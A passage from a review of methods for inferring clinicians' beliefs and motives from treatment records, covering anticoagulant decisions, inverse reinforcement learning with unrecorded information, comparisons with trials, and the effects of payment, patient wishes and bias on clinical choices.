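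The researchers studied 113,270 newly diagnosed patients of nearly 5,800 doctors in the US Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013. They used the first mention of CHADS2 in each doctor's notes to date when that doctor became aware of the guideline. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, since a doctor can know about a score without writing it down. After the first mention, the share of low-scoring patients who were treated fell by about 5 percentage points. The share of higher-scoring patients who were treated rose by less than 2 points, which could have been chance. Even doctors who had mentioned the score went against the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

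To find out whether these departures helped patients, Abaluck and colleagues used the trials to estimate how the benefit varied with patients' characteristics. They checked that estimates from some trials could predict the results of others, then applied the estimates to the veterans. At the 90th percentile of benefit, an anticoagulant reduced the risk of stroke within a year by 10 percentage points, compared with 4 points at the 10th percentile.

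After doctors learned of the score, their decisions followed the benefits it predicts about twice as closely as before. They took little account of benefits that depend on other characteristics. The table shows what the researchers estimate would happen to 10,000 patients in one year if doctors treated about half of them, as they did in practice.

| How doctors choose whom to treat | Strokes prevented |
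|---|---|
| Actual decisions | about 370 |
| Strictly by CHADS2 score | about 440 |
| Strictly by the benefit estimated from the trials | about 460 |

Strictly following CHADS2 would have prevented 18% more strokes, and an improved rule would have prevented 24% more. The doctors' actual choices did about as well as picking patients at random. If every doctor had been aware of the score but free to depart from it, the number of strokes prevented per bleed would have risen by only 1%.

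#### Did the doctors know something more?

The doctors may have had good reasons that are not recorded in the trial data. Abaluck and colleagues looked for such reasons by adding information on falls, frailty, earlier bleeding and patients' ability to attend the monitoring that the drug requires, but these facts explained very little of the doctors' choices. They also found that the trial patients who most resembled those the doctors tended to treat had not gained more than the estimates predicted.

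Doctors were reluctant to treat older and frailer patients, but this explained only part of the problem. Reassigning treatment among patients with a similar risk of death could still prevent 19% more strokes per bleed.

The analysis is weakest on bleeding. The researchers could not reliably predict who would bleed, so they assumed that an anticoagulant raises everyone's risk by 1.9 percentage points a year. The true increase may well differ between patients, and eight trials may be too few to detect this variation. If frail patients bleed more than average, some decisions that look like mistakes were sensible, and the improved rule would prevent fewer strokes per bleed than estimated.

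There is some direct evidence that doctors overestimate the danger of bleeding from anticoagulants. Abaluck and colleagues cite a 2003 survey in which physicians' estimates of how often warfarin causes bleeding in the brain were more than ten times as high as those from research. Whether physicians recommended warfarin was related to their fear of bleeding but not to the benefit they expected from the drug. A doctor with an exaggerated fear of bleeding could know the CHADS2 score by heart and still withhold warfarin, because the score would correct the doctor's estimate of stroke risk but not of bleeding risk.

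## Information the clinician had and the record lacks

When Abaluck and colleagues asked whether doctors had good reasons to withhold anticoagulants, they could check only recorded reasons, such as falls and frailty. Much of what a clinician notices never reaches a database. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, mention subtle symptoms, the patient's general appearance, early side effects and informal remarks. **Unrecorded information** is information that the clinician used in deciding but that is missing from the data, so a good decision based on it can look bad to someone who has only the data.

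*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B for those with high blood pressure. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, and the doctors always choose correctly. If the database leaves out blood pressure, the patients all look alike, yet 75% got B and 25% got A. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would suggest that B is the better treatment and that the doctors were wrong in a quarter of cases.

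Either the doctors made mistakes or the data omit the fact that made A the right choice. The recorded choices fit both explanations equally well, so the analyst has to decide between them based on how much they already trust the doctors and the data collection. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are experts who choose nearly optimally. This assumption seems more reasonable for blood pressure, where doctors see a drug's results within the hour, than for stroke prevention, where they rarely find out which patients a drug has saved.

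Which of these explanations analysts accept affects what they do next. Bovenzi and colleagues discarded the patients whose treatment was furthest from the consensus. In this example, that would remove the patients with low blood pressure, all of whom got the right treatment.

### How much information would have to be missing

Benac and colleagues ask how much unrecorded information there would have to be for the decisions to look optimal. Their method, minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning, has two stages. The computer first fits one reward function to all the patients, using only the recorded facts. It then freezes that function and gives each patient a separate adjustment:

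reward for patient n = shared reward + adjustment for patient n

The computer searches for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded treatments appear nearly optimal. The shared reward is fixed at this stage because changes to it might otherwise account for some of the behaviour that the adjustments are meant to explain.

An adjustment raises or lowers the reward for a treatment when the patient's recorded condition is close to one of a set of reference points. The method measures an adjustment's size by adding up the absolute values of these changes. It counts each adjustment once per patient, however many decisions it affects, because a single hidden fact can influence a whole course of treatment. The method fixes the scale of the adjustments because otherwise the computer could shrink them without limit and compensate by multiplying their effect on the reward.

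In the blood-pressure example, the shared reward would favour B, and patients with low pressure would need the largest adjustments, in favour of A. An analyst would learn which patients' treatment needs explaining, but not that blood pressure explains it.

The method worked well when the researchers knew what was missing. In one simulation, travellers turned left or right according to a hidden fact, and the average adjustment was 1.2. The average was 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined them. The adjustment therefore depended on how much information was hidden, not on how many decisions it affected.

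#### Results for cancer and intensive care

Benac and colleagues simulated 500 courses of treatment for a brain tumour, each with a monthly decision about chemotherapy. They also used MIMIC-IV records of 1,684 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure, in which clinicians could give fluid, a vasopressor, both or neither. In both cases they hid some of the facts from the method.

| Data | Facts available to the method | Decisions matched by shared reward | Decisions matched after adjustment | Average size of adjustment |
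|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one tumour measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Two tumour measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | 14 clinical measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Weakly predictive measurements and time | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

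The adjustments grew as the researchers hid more useful facts. In intensive care, adding measurements with little relevance to treatment hardly changed their size, while adding all the measurements more than halved it. This suggests that the method responds to information that matters for decisions, not simply to the number of columns in the data. The adjustments were still substantial with every measurement included, possibly because clinicians relied on bedside assessments that MIMIC-IV lacks.

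Much of the improvement from 63% to 89% is automatic, because the computer calculates each patient's adjustment from the treatment doctors gave that patient. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough adjustment could reproduce every decision. They also compare their match of about 90% with 50–60% for earlier methods on the same task, but the comparison is unfair if those methods had to predict treatment without a separate adjustment for each patient.

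#### What the method cannot recover

Benac and colleagues make clear that the method cannot recover the missing facts. It also cannot show that any facts are missing. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin when each patient arrives, then gives fluid throughout the stay if it lands heads and a vasopressor if it lands tails. The method would need adjustments about as large as if the doctor had based the same choices on the result of an important test. A mistake that all the doctors share needs no adjustment, because it becomes part of the shared reward.

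The size therefore estimates how much information must be missing if the doctors chose well. Hospitals could still use it to decide where to collect better data, and analysts to decide when to be cautious. Both need to know what happened to the patients to find out whether the doctors did choose well.

### Testing for useful information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether doctors' decisions reflect useful information that isn't in the record. Suppose two patients have the same recorded facts, but doctors admit one to hospital and send the other home. It later turns out that only one of them needed hospital care. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the recorded facts, they were as likely to have admitted the wrong patient as the right one.

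The test pairs up patients whose recorded facts are the same or very similar. A computer then randomly swaps the decisions within pairs many times and counts how often the shuffled decisions fit the outcomes better than the real ones. With ten pairs like the one above, doctors with no extra information would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. The test is less reliable when the matches are inexact, because doctors may be responding to the remaining recorded differences.

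Alur and colleagues studied emergency patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel, comparing doctors' decisions to admit or discharge them with a common risk score that uses nine inputs. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, yet their decisions contained useful information that it lacked. This is possible because a doctor may notice something important and still give the wrong weight to ordinary facts. Some of the extra information may have been elsewhere in the chart, since the finding concerns only the nine inputs.

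The test suits predictions better than treatments. If a drug works, treated patients will tend to do better than matched untreated ones, even if the doctor chose whom to treat by tossing a coin. A researcher using the test would then mistake the drug's effect for the doctor's insight.

### Comparing usual care with a trial

A randomised trial can solve this problem by showing what the treatment does when doctors don't choose who gets it. Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, compare trial results with **usual care**, the mix of treatment decisions that clinicians make when no study or software directs them. They score outcomes from 0 to 1, with higher scores better, and use four quantities:

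- V_T is the average outcome if everyone gets the treatment.
- V_C is the average outcome if no one gets it.
- V_U is the average outcome under usual care.
- p is the share of patients who get the treatment under usual care.

A trial can supply V_T and V_C if its results apply to the same population, and ordinary records supply V_U and p. Shahn and Stensrud then calculate

G = V_U − (pV_T + (1 − p)V_C)

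The part in brackets is the average outcome if doctors treated the same share of patients but picked them at random. G is therefore how much better the average outcome was with the doctors' actual choices than with random ones.

It is also the covariance between being treated and benefiting, a measure of how far the two go together. As before, A is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. Let Δ stand for the treatment's effect on that patient, Y(1) − Y(0). The patient's outcome under usual care is Y(0) + AΔ. Writing E for an average over all patients, we get

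V_U = V_C + E(AΔ)

pV_T + (1 − p)V_C = V_C + E(A)E(Δ)

G = E(AΔ) − E(A)E(Δ) = cov(A, Δ)

G is positive if treated patients gain more from treatment than untreated patients would have gained.

Suppose 60% of patients survive if no one gets a drug and 70% survive if everyone does. Doctors give it to half of their patients, and 68% survive. If a lottery chose which half got the drug, the survival rate would be 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.65, so G is 0.68 − 0.65 = 0.03. The doctors' choices are informative, but treating everyone would save two more patients in every hundred.

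Usual care raises survival by 8 points over treating no one. All of this gain comes from the treated half, so those patients gain 16 points on average. Treating everyone would add 2 points, all from the untreated half, so those patients would gain 4 points on average. The doctors picked the half with more to gain but withheld a useful drug from the rest. We cannot tell from G alone whether they underestimated the drug's benefit or had a high treatment threshold.

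A positive G also doesn't prove that the doctors used unrecorded information. If the drug works best in young patients and doctors give it mostly to them, G will be positive even though age is in every record. To look for unrecorded information, an analyst should calculate G among patients with the same recorded characteristics. If it is still positive, the doctors were responding to something else that predicts benefit, whether they knew it or not.

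#### Predicting death and predicting benefit

Mueller and Pearl's invented drug trial shows why this differs from an ordinary comparison of treated and untreated patients. Among men, 49% survive if assigned the drug and 21% if not. When men choose for themselves, 70% take the drug and 70% of all the men survive. If a lottery gave the drug to the same share of men, about 41% would survive, so G, the difference, is 0.29.

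In Mueller and Pearl's example, women have almost the same trial results as men, and 70% of them also choose the drug. But only 27% of the women who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it. About 40% of the women survive overall, so G is about −0.01. The women's choices strongly predict who is likely to die but give almost no information about who will benefit. Mueller and Pearl suggest that many of the women who took the drug already had advanced disease.

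Doctors could similarly base treatment on an unrecorded sign of severe illness without being better at finding the patients whom treatment will help. A G near zero or negative does not show that every doctor lacks knowledge of who will benefit, since some may choose well and others badly.

### How many doctors could match treating everyone?

If treating everyone gives better results than usual care, a patient may wonder whether to trust a doctor who advises against treatment. Shahn and Stensrud derive an upper limit on the share of encounters with doctors who would do at least as well as treating everyone if they applied their own policy to the whole population:

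share ≤ (V_U − V_C) / (V_T − V_C)

In the example this is 0.08 / 0.10 = 80%. Suppose 80% of encounters are with doctors who achieve 70% survival, the same as treating everyone would, and the rest are with doctors who achieve 60%, the same as treating no one would. Average survival is then 68%, as observed. If more than 80% of encounters were with the better doctors, the average would be above 68% unless some of the other doctors did worse than treating no one.

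The true share could be far lower than 80%. If every doctor achieved 68%, none would match the policy of treating everyone, and the four quantities would be the same.

The limit is lower for doctors who do better than treating everyone by a given margin. For a margin of 5 points, it is 0.08 / 0.15, or 53% of encounters, and reaching it would require all other encounters to be with doctors who do no better than treating no one. A patient who follows a doctor's advice instead of just taking the treatment would gain 5 points with a good doctor and lose 10 with a bad one, so the patient should be more than two-thirds sure that the doctor is good before following the advice. That would require some evidence beyond these averages, such as the doctor's past results.

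When there is a margin, the share of patients treated can lower the limit further. In one of Shahn and Stensrud's examples, treating everyone improves the average outcome by 25 points over treating no one, but usual care improves it by only 5. Usual care therefore falls 20 points short of treating everyone, so at least 20 in every 100 patients missed a treatment that would have helped them. If doctors treat 79 in every 100, only 21 go untreated, so at most one of those 21 could have been better off without treatment. The limit for a 5-point margin is then 10%, compared with 17% if doctors treat 75 in every 100.

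#### The assumptions behind the limit

The calculation assumes that doctors' treatment policies are unrelated to the kinds of patients they see. This would be false if, for example, the patients with the most to gain went to teaching hospitals, where recently trained doctors treated more aggressively. The calculation also requires the outcome score to include everything that matters, such as side effects or how long a replacement heart valve lasts.

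Shahn and Stensrud also assume that no doctor does worse than treating no one. This can make good doctors seem rarer than they are, although Shahn and Stensrud describe the assumption as charitable. If 90% of encounters were with doctors who achieved 70% survival and 10% were with doctors who achieved 50%, the average would still be 68%, but the share of good doctors would be above the supposed limit of 80%.

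The analysis also covers only one decision at one time, so it would miss a doctor's skill in waiting for the right moment to treat. Data from before the trial can also mislead. Once the results are known, many doctors may start treating almost everyone, and those who still withhold treatment from a particular patient are probably more confident in that choice than doctors were before the trial.

### Asking clinicians what they would do

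These methods infer private knowledge from averages. It may be more useful to record what the clinician intends for each patient and treat that intention as a patient characteristic, like age. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2022), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, suggest asking a doctor, "if you were to choose, would you transfer the patient to an ICU?" A treatment rule could then use the answer along with the facts already in the record.

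They prove that the best rule with access to the answer is at least as good as the best rule without it, because a rule can always ignore an answer that doesn't help. It can also do the opposite of what the doctor intends if that gives better results. In the earlier drug example, the best rule would treat both halves of the patients, since the drug helps each. If the patients the doctors left untreated would instead have lost 4 points from the drug, the best rule would follow the doctors.

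Stensrud and colleagues applied the idea to prompt admission to intensive care, using data based on 13,011 patients at British hospitals. They had no trial, so they relied on differences in how full the units were, which affect who gets a bed but should not otherwise affect survival. Actual seven-day survival was 86%. They estimated it would be 93% under the best rule based on age, sex and an organ failure score, and 97% under a rule that also used the doctor's choice. The 95% confidence intervals were 40% to 100% and 77% to 100%, far too wide to show that either rule would improve on what the doctors did.

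#### Learning from intentions without recording them

Few trials record what the doctor would have chosen. For a single decision between two options, Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, show that an analyst can still estimate the treatment's benefit for each intention by combining a trial with ordinary records:

benefit for patients the doctor would treat = (V_U − V_C) / p

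benefit for patients the doctor would not treat = (V_T − V_U) / (1 − p)

These formulas give the 16 and 4 points in the earlier example. They work because, in usual care, the treatment a patient gets shows what the doctor intended.

Mueller and Pearl regard a 21% chance that the drug will kill a man as a serious concern. Dawid and Senn reply that if nobody knows whether a particular man would choose the drug, he should get it, because it raises men's survival on average. They seem right, but asking him would be better still, because more men survive when each gets what he would have chosen than when all get the drug.

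They also doubt that trials and ordinary records are similar enough to combine. In TARGET, an arthritis trial, two sub-studies followed nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed at the outset, and patients who took the same drug had different outcomes in each. Hospital records are likely to differ from a trial more than these sub-studies differed from each other.

A simple check can catch some mismatches between usual-care data and trial data. If 40% of all patients in usual care both took a drug and survived, at least 40% should survive in a trial that gives the drug to everyone. If only 30% do, and chance cannot explain the gap, the two data sets are incompatible. Data sets that pass the check may still be incompatible.

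#### Knowledge or habit

A doctor's stated intention may reflect habit more than knowledge of the patient. Shahn and Stensrud imagine some doctors who always treat, some who never do, and others who treat only patients with red hair. We would learn about the doctor from these intentions and, in the last case, about the patient's hair, but not about who will benefit from treatment.

If the doctors' answers were pure habit, a rule fitted to enough data would give them no weight. Relying on the answers is more dangerous when a hospital adopts a rule that worked elsewhere. Suppose careful doctors at one hospital say yes to treating the half of their patients who would gain 10 points and no to treating the half who would lose 5. The best rule at that hospital is to follow the doctors. At another hospital with similar patients, the doctors say no to everyone out of habit. Following them would leave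 every patient untreated, although treating everyone would improve the average outcome by 2.5 points.

Researchers could reduce this problem by recording which doctor gave each answer. Shahn and Stensrud explain that, with enough patients per doctor, researchers could measure how well each doctor's policy works, after adjusting for differences between patients. It would also help to ask doctors how confident they are and why, because a yes based on "I always do this" deserves different weight from one based on "her breathing looks worse than her numbers."

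#### Intentions over a course of treatment

Intentions are harder to study when clinicians make several decisions about the same patient. Once a trial randomizes a patient's first treatment, ordinary records cannot show what the clinician would have wanted next. Asking clinicians at every step may not help much. Laurendeau and colleagues point out that clinicians have little reason to think hard about a choice they can't carry out, especially after an algorithm has repeatedly overruled them.

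They therefore propose letting clinicians make the early decisions, when much of what they know is not yet in the data, and switching to an algorithm once it is likely to do better. The timing of the switch can vary by patient, and the algorithm can use the clinicians' earlier choices as evidence. Something like this happened in a 1998 trial of anticoagulant dosing. Doctors chose the doses for 79% of patients in the computer group during the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for them to trust it. That group's clotting measurements then stayed closer to the target than those of patients whose doctors chose the doses throughout.

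To find the best time to switch, Laurendeau and colleagues suggest randomising the time at which each patient leaves usual care and enters the trial. Researchers would then have a record of what clinicians freely chose up to that point, which current trials seldom provide. One study of chronic back pain randomly assigned 630 patients to treatments at the start and again three months later, but did not record what their physicians would have recommended.

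## Payment, patient wishes and other reasons for a choice

A fee, a patient's request, a lack of stock or a department's custom can determine which treatment a patient gets. Researchers have changed some of these conditions in experiments, and clinicians who knew which treatment was better often gave the other one. These results are evidence against Chan and colleagues' argument that a clinician who knowingly passes over the treatment with the best expected outcome must have malicious intent. If they were right, we could usually infer clinicians' beliefs from their choices, since few clinicians are malicious.

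### Payment

When a hospital earns more from one treatment than from another, its doctors have a reason to prefer the more profitable one. To measure the effect of such incentives, Kairies-Schwarz and Souček (2020), in *Performance Pay in Hospitals*, asked 16 German hospital physicians to treat eight invented patients with heart disease or diabetes. For each patient, the physicians chose between the treatment that guidelines recommended and a more profitable one. The screen showed the guideline, so they knew which treatment was recommended. They played for real money and earned €58 on average.

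The physicians chose the recommended treatment 74% of the time, and only two chose it for every patient. When they treated the same eight patients again under a scheme that added a bonus for good quality and a penalty for poor quality, they chose it 84% of the time. That overall increase could have been chance, but the increase in the four cases with the largest financial temptation was statistically significant (p = 0.015). In one of those cases, a choice between a drug and a procedure, recommended choices rose from 50% to about 81%.

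The patients and the guidelines were the same in both rounds, so the new payment scheme is the most likely reason for the change. An analyst who saw only the choices would conclude that the physicians had raised their opinion of the recommended treatments. Two physicians also took the profitable option for one patient to make up for budget losses on others. An analyst who scored each decision separately would mistake this for doubt about the recommended treatment for that patient.

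The experiment was small, and everyone saw the two rounds in the same order, so some physicians may simply have reconsidered. No real patient could suffer, which makes choosing the money easier. Kairies-Schwarz and Souček point out that the profitable option was not necessarily harmful, and that a doctor who departs from a guideline may hold a different expert opinion. Such differences of opinion could explain some of the first-round choices, but not why physicians switched when the payment changed. Medical students responded more strongly, going from 38% to 63%.

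Payment affects real care too. In 1997, Medicare merged its 210 payment areas into 89, which raised fees in some places and lowered them in others for reasons that had little to do with local patients. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that a 2% increase in fees led to a 3% increase in care. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded most, while dialysis and cancer procedures hardly responded. This makes sense if doctors care about both patients and income, because payment is more likely to change a decision when the medical arguments are evenly balanced.

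Another test is how doctors treat their own colleagues. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, found that mothers who were physicians were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean section than other mothers. Only a quarter of the gap arose because physicians went to different doctors or hospitals. Financial incentives affected the treatment of other mothers but had little effect on the treatment of physicians. If obstetricians performed the extra operations because they believed they benefited patients, we would expect them to offer them to colleagues as often, although physicians are also better able to refuse.

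Payment also affects heart-attack care. *Physician Incentives and Treatment Choices in Heart Attack Management* estimates that 20% of patients would get different treatment if doctors received one bundled payment instead of a fee for each service. Chandra and Staiger's comparison of hospitals by type of owner could not rule out such a financial motive, because hospitals of every type may share it.

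### How a fee increase can look like a change of mind

Suppose a clinic believes that a procedure raises the chance of a good outcome by 3 percentage points, and its treatment threshold is also 3 points. The clinic then treats 50% of suitable patients under the logistic rule used earlier. Now suppose the fee rises by 10%. If use responds to the fee as Medicare care did on average, use rises by 15%, from 50% to 57.5% of suitable patients.

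With a steepness of 0.5 per point, we can work out how far the gap between perceived benefit and threshold must have moved:

log(0.575 / 0.425) / 0.5 = 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6 points

| | Before the fee increase | After it, in fact | After it, according to a belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit (points) | 3 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Threshold (points) | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Patients treated | 50% | 57.5% | 57.5% |

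The clinic's opinion of the procedure is the same as before, but the higher fee has made it willing to treat for a smaller benefit. A model that keeps the threshold fixed has to explain the extra treatment by a rise in perceived benefit of 0.6 points, or a fifth. Inverse online learning has this weakness because it fits a single threshold to the whole sequence of decisions. If the fee increase happened to follow a few good outcomes, the model might even report that the clinic had learned from them. (The Medicare figure includes a shift to more intensive services, so the 57.5% is only an illustration.)

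An analyst who knows the fees can check whether payment affects choices by comparing clinics whose fees rose with similar clinics whose fees did not. News of a successful trial should reach both groups, whereas a fee increase should affect only one. The check fails when several things change together. *Assessing social values for California's efforts* describes three hospitals that negotiated a flat rate for all births, however the baby was delivered. Caesareans among low-risk first-time mothers fell by 20% in less than a year, but the hospitals had also started a quality programme and begun giving doctors feedback on their own rates. The flat rate may have changed the doctors' motives, and the feedback may have changed their beliefs, so we can't work out from the 20% fall alone how much each contributed.

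### Patients' wishes and missing supplies

Oral rehydration salts (ORS) are a cheap treatment that could prevent almost all deaths from childhood diarrhoea. Most health care providers in developing countries know this, yet few prescribe them. Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues investigated why in a randomised trial with more than 2,000 providers in 253 Indian towns (*What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, 2024). They sent actors who pretended to have a two-year-old with diarrhoea. Some asked for ORS, others asked for antibiotics, and the rest expressed no preference.

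Providers gave or prescribed ORS to 28% of the actors who expressed no preference and 55% of those who asked for it. On average, providers thought only 18% of their patients wanted ORS, although it was the treatment patients most often preferred in household surveys.

To test whether profit affected prescribing, the researchers had some actors tell the provider that they would buy the medicine elsewhere. This had no effect on ORS prescribing on average, though it raised it by 9 percentage points at pharmacies. The researchers also gave a six-week supply of ORS to all providers in half of the towns, which raised its use by 7 percentage points overall and by 17 points at clinics that sell medicines. They estimate that providers' mistaken ideas about what patients want explain 42% of the failure to prescribe ORS, lack of stock 6% and financial incentives 5%.

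Someone who fitted a belief model to these providers' records would conclude that they thought ORS was of little use. A health ministry might then pay for lectures on its benefits, which most of the providers already knew. The providers were instead mistaken about what their patients wanted.

By contrast, Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, found that the overuse of antibiotics in China was largely due to financial incentives, not to doctors believing that patients wanted antibiotics or would benefit from them. Even a token gift, such as a pen, significantly influenced what the doctors did. An analyst therefore can't assume that the main motive in one country or for one treatment applies to another.

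Patients can also refuse treatment or be unable to pay for it, and both were among the reasons that Chinese hospitals gave for not reopening a blocked artery. A shortage of beds can limit a doctor's choice in the same way as a shortage of supplies. If intensive care is full, a doctor may send a patient to an ordinary ward while believing that intensive care would be much better. In all these cases, the model underestimates the benefit that the doctor perceives.

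### Fear of litigation and local habit

Fear of litigation, by contrast, usually raises the estimate of expected benefit. Doctors who order a scan in case the patient later sues appear to expect more benefit from it than they really do. Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, asked American cardiologists and primary care doctors whether they had intervened for non-clinical reasons in the past year. The table shows the share who had done so at least sometimes.

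| Reason for intervening | Physicians |
|---|---|
| Patient's expectations | 54% |
| Fear of a malpractice claim | 39% |
| Colleagues' expectations | 38% |
| Practice's finances | 9% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim about malicious intent, unless a large share of doctors are malicious. They probably understate the influence of money, which doctors may be reluctant to admit or may not notice. Fear of litigation was common, but doctors who reported it were not significantly more likely to recommend aggressive treatment in the survey's test cases. This fear may increase the amount of care everywhere without explaining why some doctors provide more than others.

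Local habit is harder to separate from belief. Cutler and colleagues cite research in which cardiologists who moved to another region changed their practice to fit local norms. Anyone using a belief model would infer that these cardiologists had changed their minds. Some may have been persuaded by their new colleagues, but others may have wanted to fit in. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* describes a case in which habit and belief coincided. In the early 1980s, American regions differed widely in how often surgeons operated on enlarged prostates, because local urologists held different theories about the benefits and harms. Inferring the urologists' beliefs from their operations would have worked quite well here. But the same records would have been a poor guide to what patients wanted, because most patients followed the recommendation and on average they would have preferred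 fewer operations.

### Differences between groups of patients

Bias can enter a treatment decision in several ways. A doctor may demand a larger benefit before treating a Black patient, may wrongly expect the treatment to work less well, or may listen less carefully and miss a symptom. The patient may also be at a hospital that offers less to everyone.

In Cutler and colleagues' analysis of 560,392 Medicare heart-attack patients, about 26% had a stent on the day of admission, when it does the most good. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and neighbourhood income, the rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for Black patients than for other patients. The researchers were studying regional spending, so they did not investigate the cause. Black patients may have arrived later, refused stents more often or gone to hospitals that did fewer of them.

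If we apply the logistic rule with a steepness of 0.5, a fall from 26% to 22% looks like a drop in perceived benefit of about 0.4 points. If we then reported that "doctors expect stents to help Black patients less", we would be attributing the difference in treatment to a medical opinion that perhaps no doctor held, and we could make discrimination look like clinical judgement.

Patient outcomes can help show whether doctors set a higher bar for treating one group, as in research on CT scans for lung clots. If they do, the patients in that group whom they only just decide to treat should benefit more than the corresponding patients in other groups. Researchers can also show doctors the same case while varying the patient's characteristics. Cutler and colleagues cite a video experiment that did this and found that follow-up visits differed by the patient's sex but not by race or income.

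### What clinicians say they expect

Since many motives can affect a choice, it seems natural to ask clinicians directly how much they think a treatment helps. In *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 542 American primary care clinicians, about half of them still in training, to read about four patients and estimate the chance that a treatment would prevent a bad outcome.

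| Treatment | Outcome to prevent | Median estimate of benefit | Benefit according to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin for atrial fibrillation | Stroke within 1 year | 50% | 0.2–1% |
| Drugs for mildly raised blood pressure | Heart attack, stroke or similar event within 5 years | 30% | 0–3.3% |
| Bisphosphonate for osteoporosis | Hip fracture within 5 years | 40% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Statin for mildly raised cholesterol | Heart attack, stroke or similar event within 5 years | 20% | 0.3–2% |

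Clinicians who gave higher estimates also said they recommended the treatment more often. For warfarin, those who put the benefit near 1% said they recommended it to about 35% of similar patients, compared with about 60% for those who gave the median answer of 50%. This supports the basic idea behind belief models, that treatment becomes more likely as perceived benefit rises. But the correlation for warfarin was 0.46, so differences in the estimates account for only about a fifth of the variation in how often clinicians said they recommended it. Some of the link may also arise because clinicians who frequently prescribe a drug assume that it must work well. The 2003 warfarin survey that Abaluck and colleagues cite found no such link.

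British general practitioners (GPs) made similar errors. Treadwell, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, asked 443 of them about 13 treatments. The average true effect was 2.9 percentage points, and the average answer was wrong by 17.5 points. Of the answers, 10.9% were within one point of the truth and 87.7% were too high. The GPs overestimated harms as well as benefits, so the two errors may partly cancel out in their prescribing decisions.

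Clinicians also differ in how much they care about particular harms. In *Variability of the impact of adverse events on physicians' decision making*, Cozmuta, Merkel and colleagues (2014) surveyed 118 physicians at a rheumatology conference about two drugs for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Trials had found the drugs equally effective, with similar overall rates of side effects. The physicians repeatedly chose which of five side effects would influence their decision most, and the researchers used the answers to divide 100 points among 23 side effects. The weight on cancer ranged from 0.1 to 13.1 points, and the weight on sepsis from 5.4 to 14.7.

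Cyclophosphamide can cause cancer, and rituximab is not associated with it. Two rheumatologists who agree about every risk could prescribe different drugs because one worries more about cancer. Someone using a belief model would wrongly conclude that they disagree about how well the drugs work. Cozmuta and colleagues did not check what the physicians prescribed. They also told the physicians to consider both how likely and how severe each side effect was, so the weights mix beliefs with values.

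### Are survey answers a sound check?

The warfarin answers can't all be literal. The median clinician thought the patient had a 5% chance of a stroke without treatment, and warfarin can't prevent a stroke in 50% of such patients if only 5% would have one. In this scenario, 70% of clinicians gave a benefit larger than the risk itself. Many probably meant that warfarin halves the risk. Halving a 5% risk prevents 2.5 strokes per 100 patients, which is still too high but much closer to the truth than 50. An analyst who used the 50% to calibrate a belief model would overstate the benefit these clinicians expect by a factor of about 20.

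Treadwell and colleagues took more care to prevent this confusion. They explained the term "absolute risk reduction" and also asked how many of 100 similar people would avoid the outcome. The GPs still overestimated, so the wording of the question is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Guessing may also contribute. When the right answer is about 3 out of 100, a guess can be far too high but only slightly too low. Almost two-thirds of the GPs had low or very low confidence in their answers, and some may never have thought about the number before taking the survey.

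Clinicians also don't always do what they say they would. In *Management of childhood diarrhea among private providers in Uttar Pradesh, India*, providers chose ORS and zinc more often when asked about a described case than when researchers watched them prescribe. Described cases predict differences between regions better. Cutler and colleagues asked doctors how they would treat patients with severe heart failure and how often they would see patients with stable conditions. The answers explained over 60% of the variation in end-of-life spending across 74 American regions, while patients' stated preferences alone explained 20%.

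Cutler and colleagues conclude that doctors' beliefs are the most important cause of the regional differences. However, they define belief as whatever remains in a doctor's answers after accounting for money, type of practice and similar factors, so it could include habit or a motive that the survey measured badly. This remainder is good evidence that doctors differ in ways that payment doesn't easily explain, but it doesn't directly measure how much benefit they expect.

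Surveys are therefore a useful check on the order of inferred beliefs but a poor check on their size. If a model ranks one group of doctors as more optimistic about warfarin than another, the first group should also give more optimistic survey answers. A better check would be to ask a doctor, just before the decision about a real patient, how many of 100 similar patients would have a stroke with the drug and how many would have one without it. The doctor could separately record what the patient wanted and whether the treatment was available.

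### Accusing individual clinicians

Wrongly inferring a motive does the most damage when it concerns a named doctor. Cutler and colleagues point out that a doctor who honestly overrates a treatment will overuse it in much the same way as one who overtreats on purpose. The first needs better evidence or feedback, whereas the second may deserve to lose their licence. If a hospital treats Chan and colleagues' assumption as a fact about its staff, it will suspect the motives of any doctor whose choices the model cannot reconcile with good intentions.

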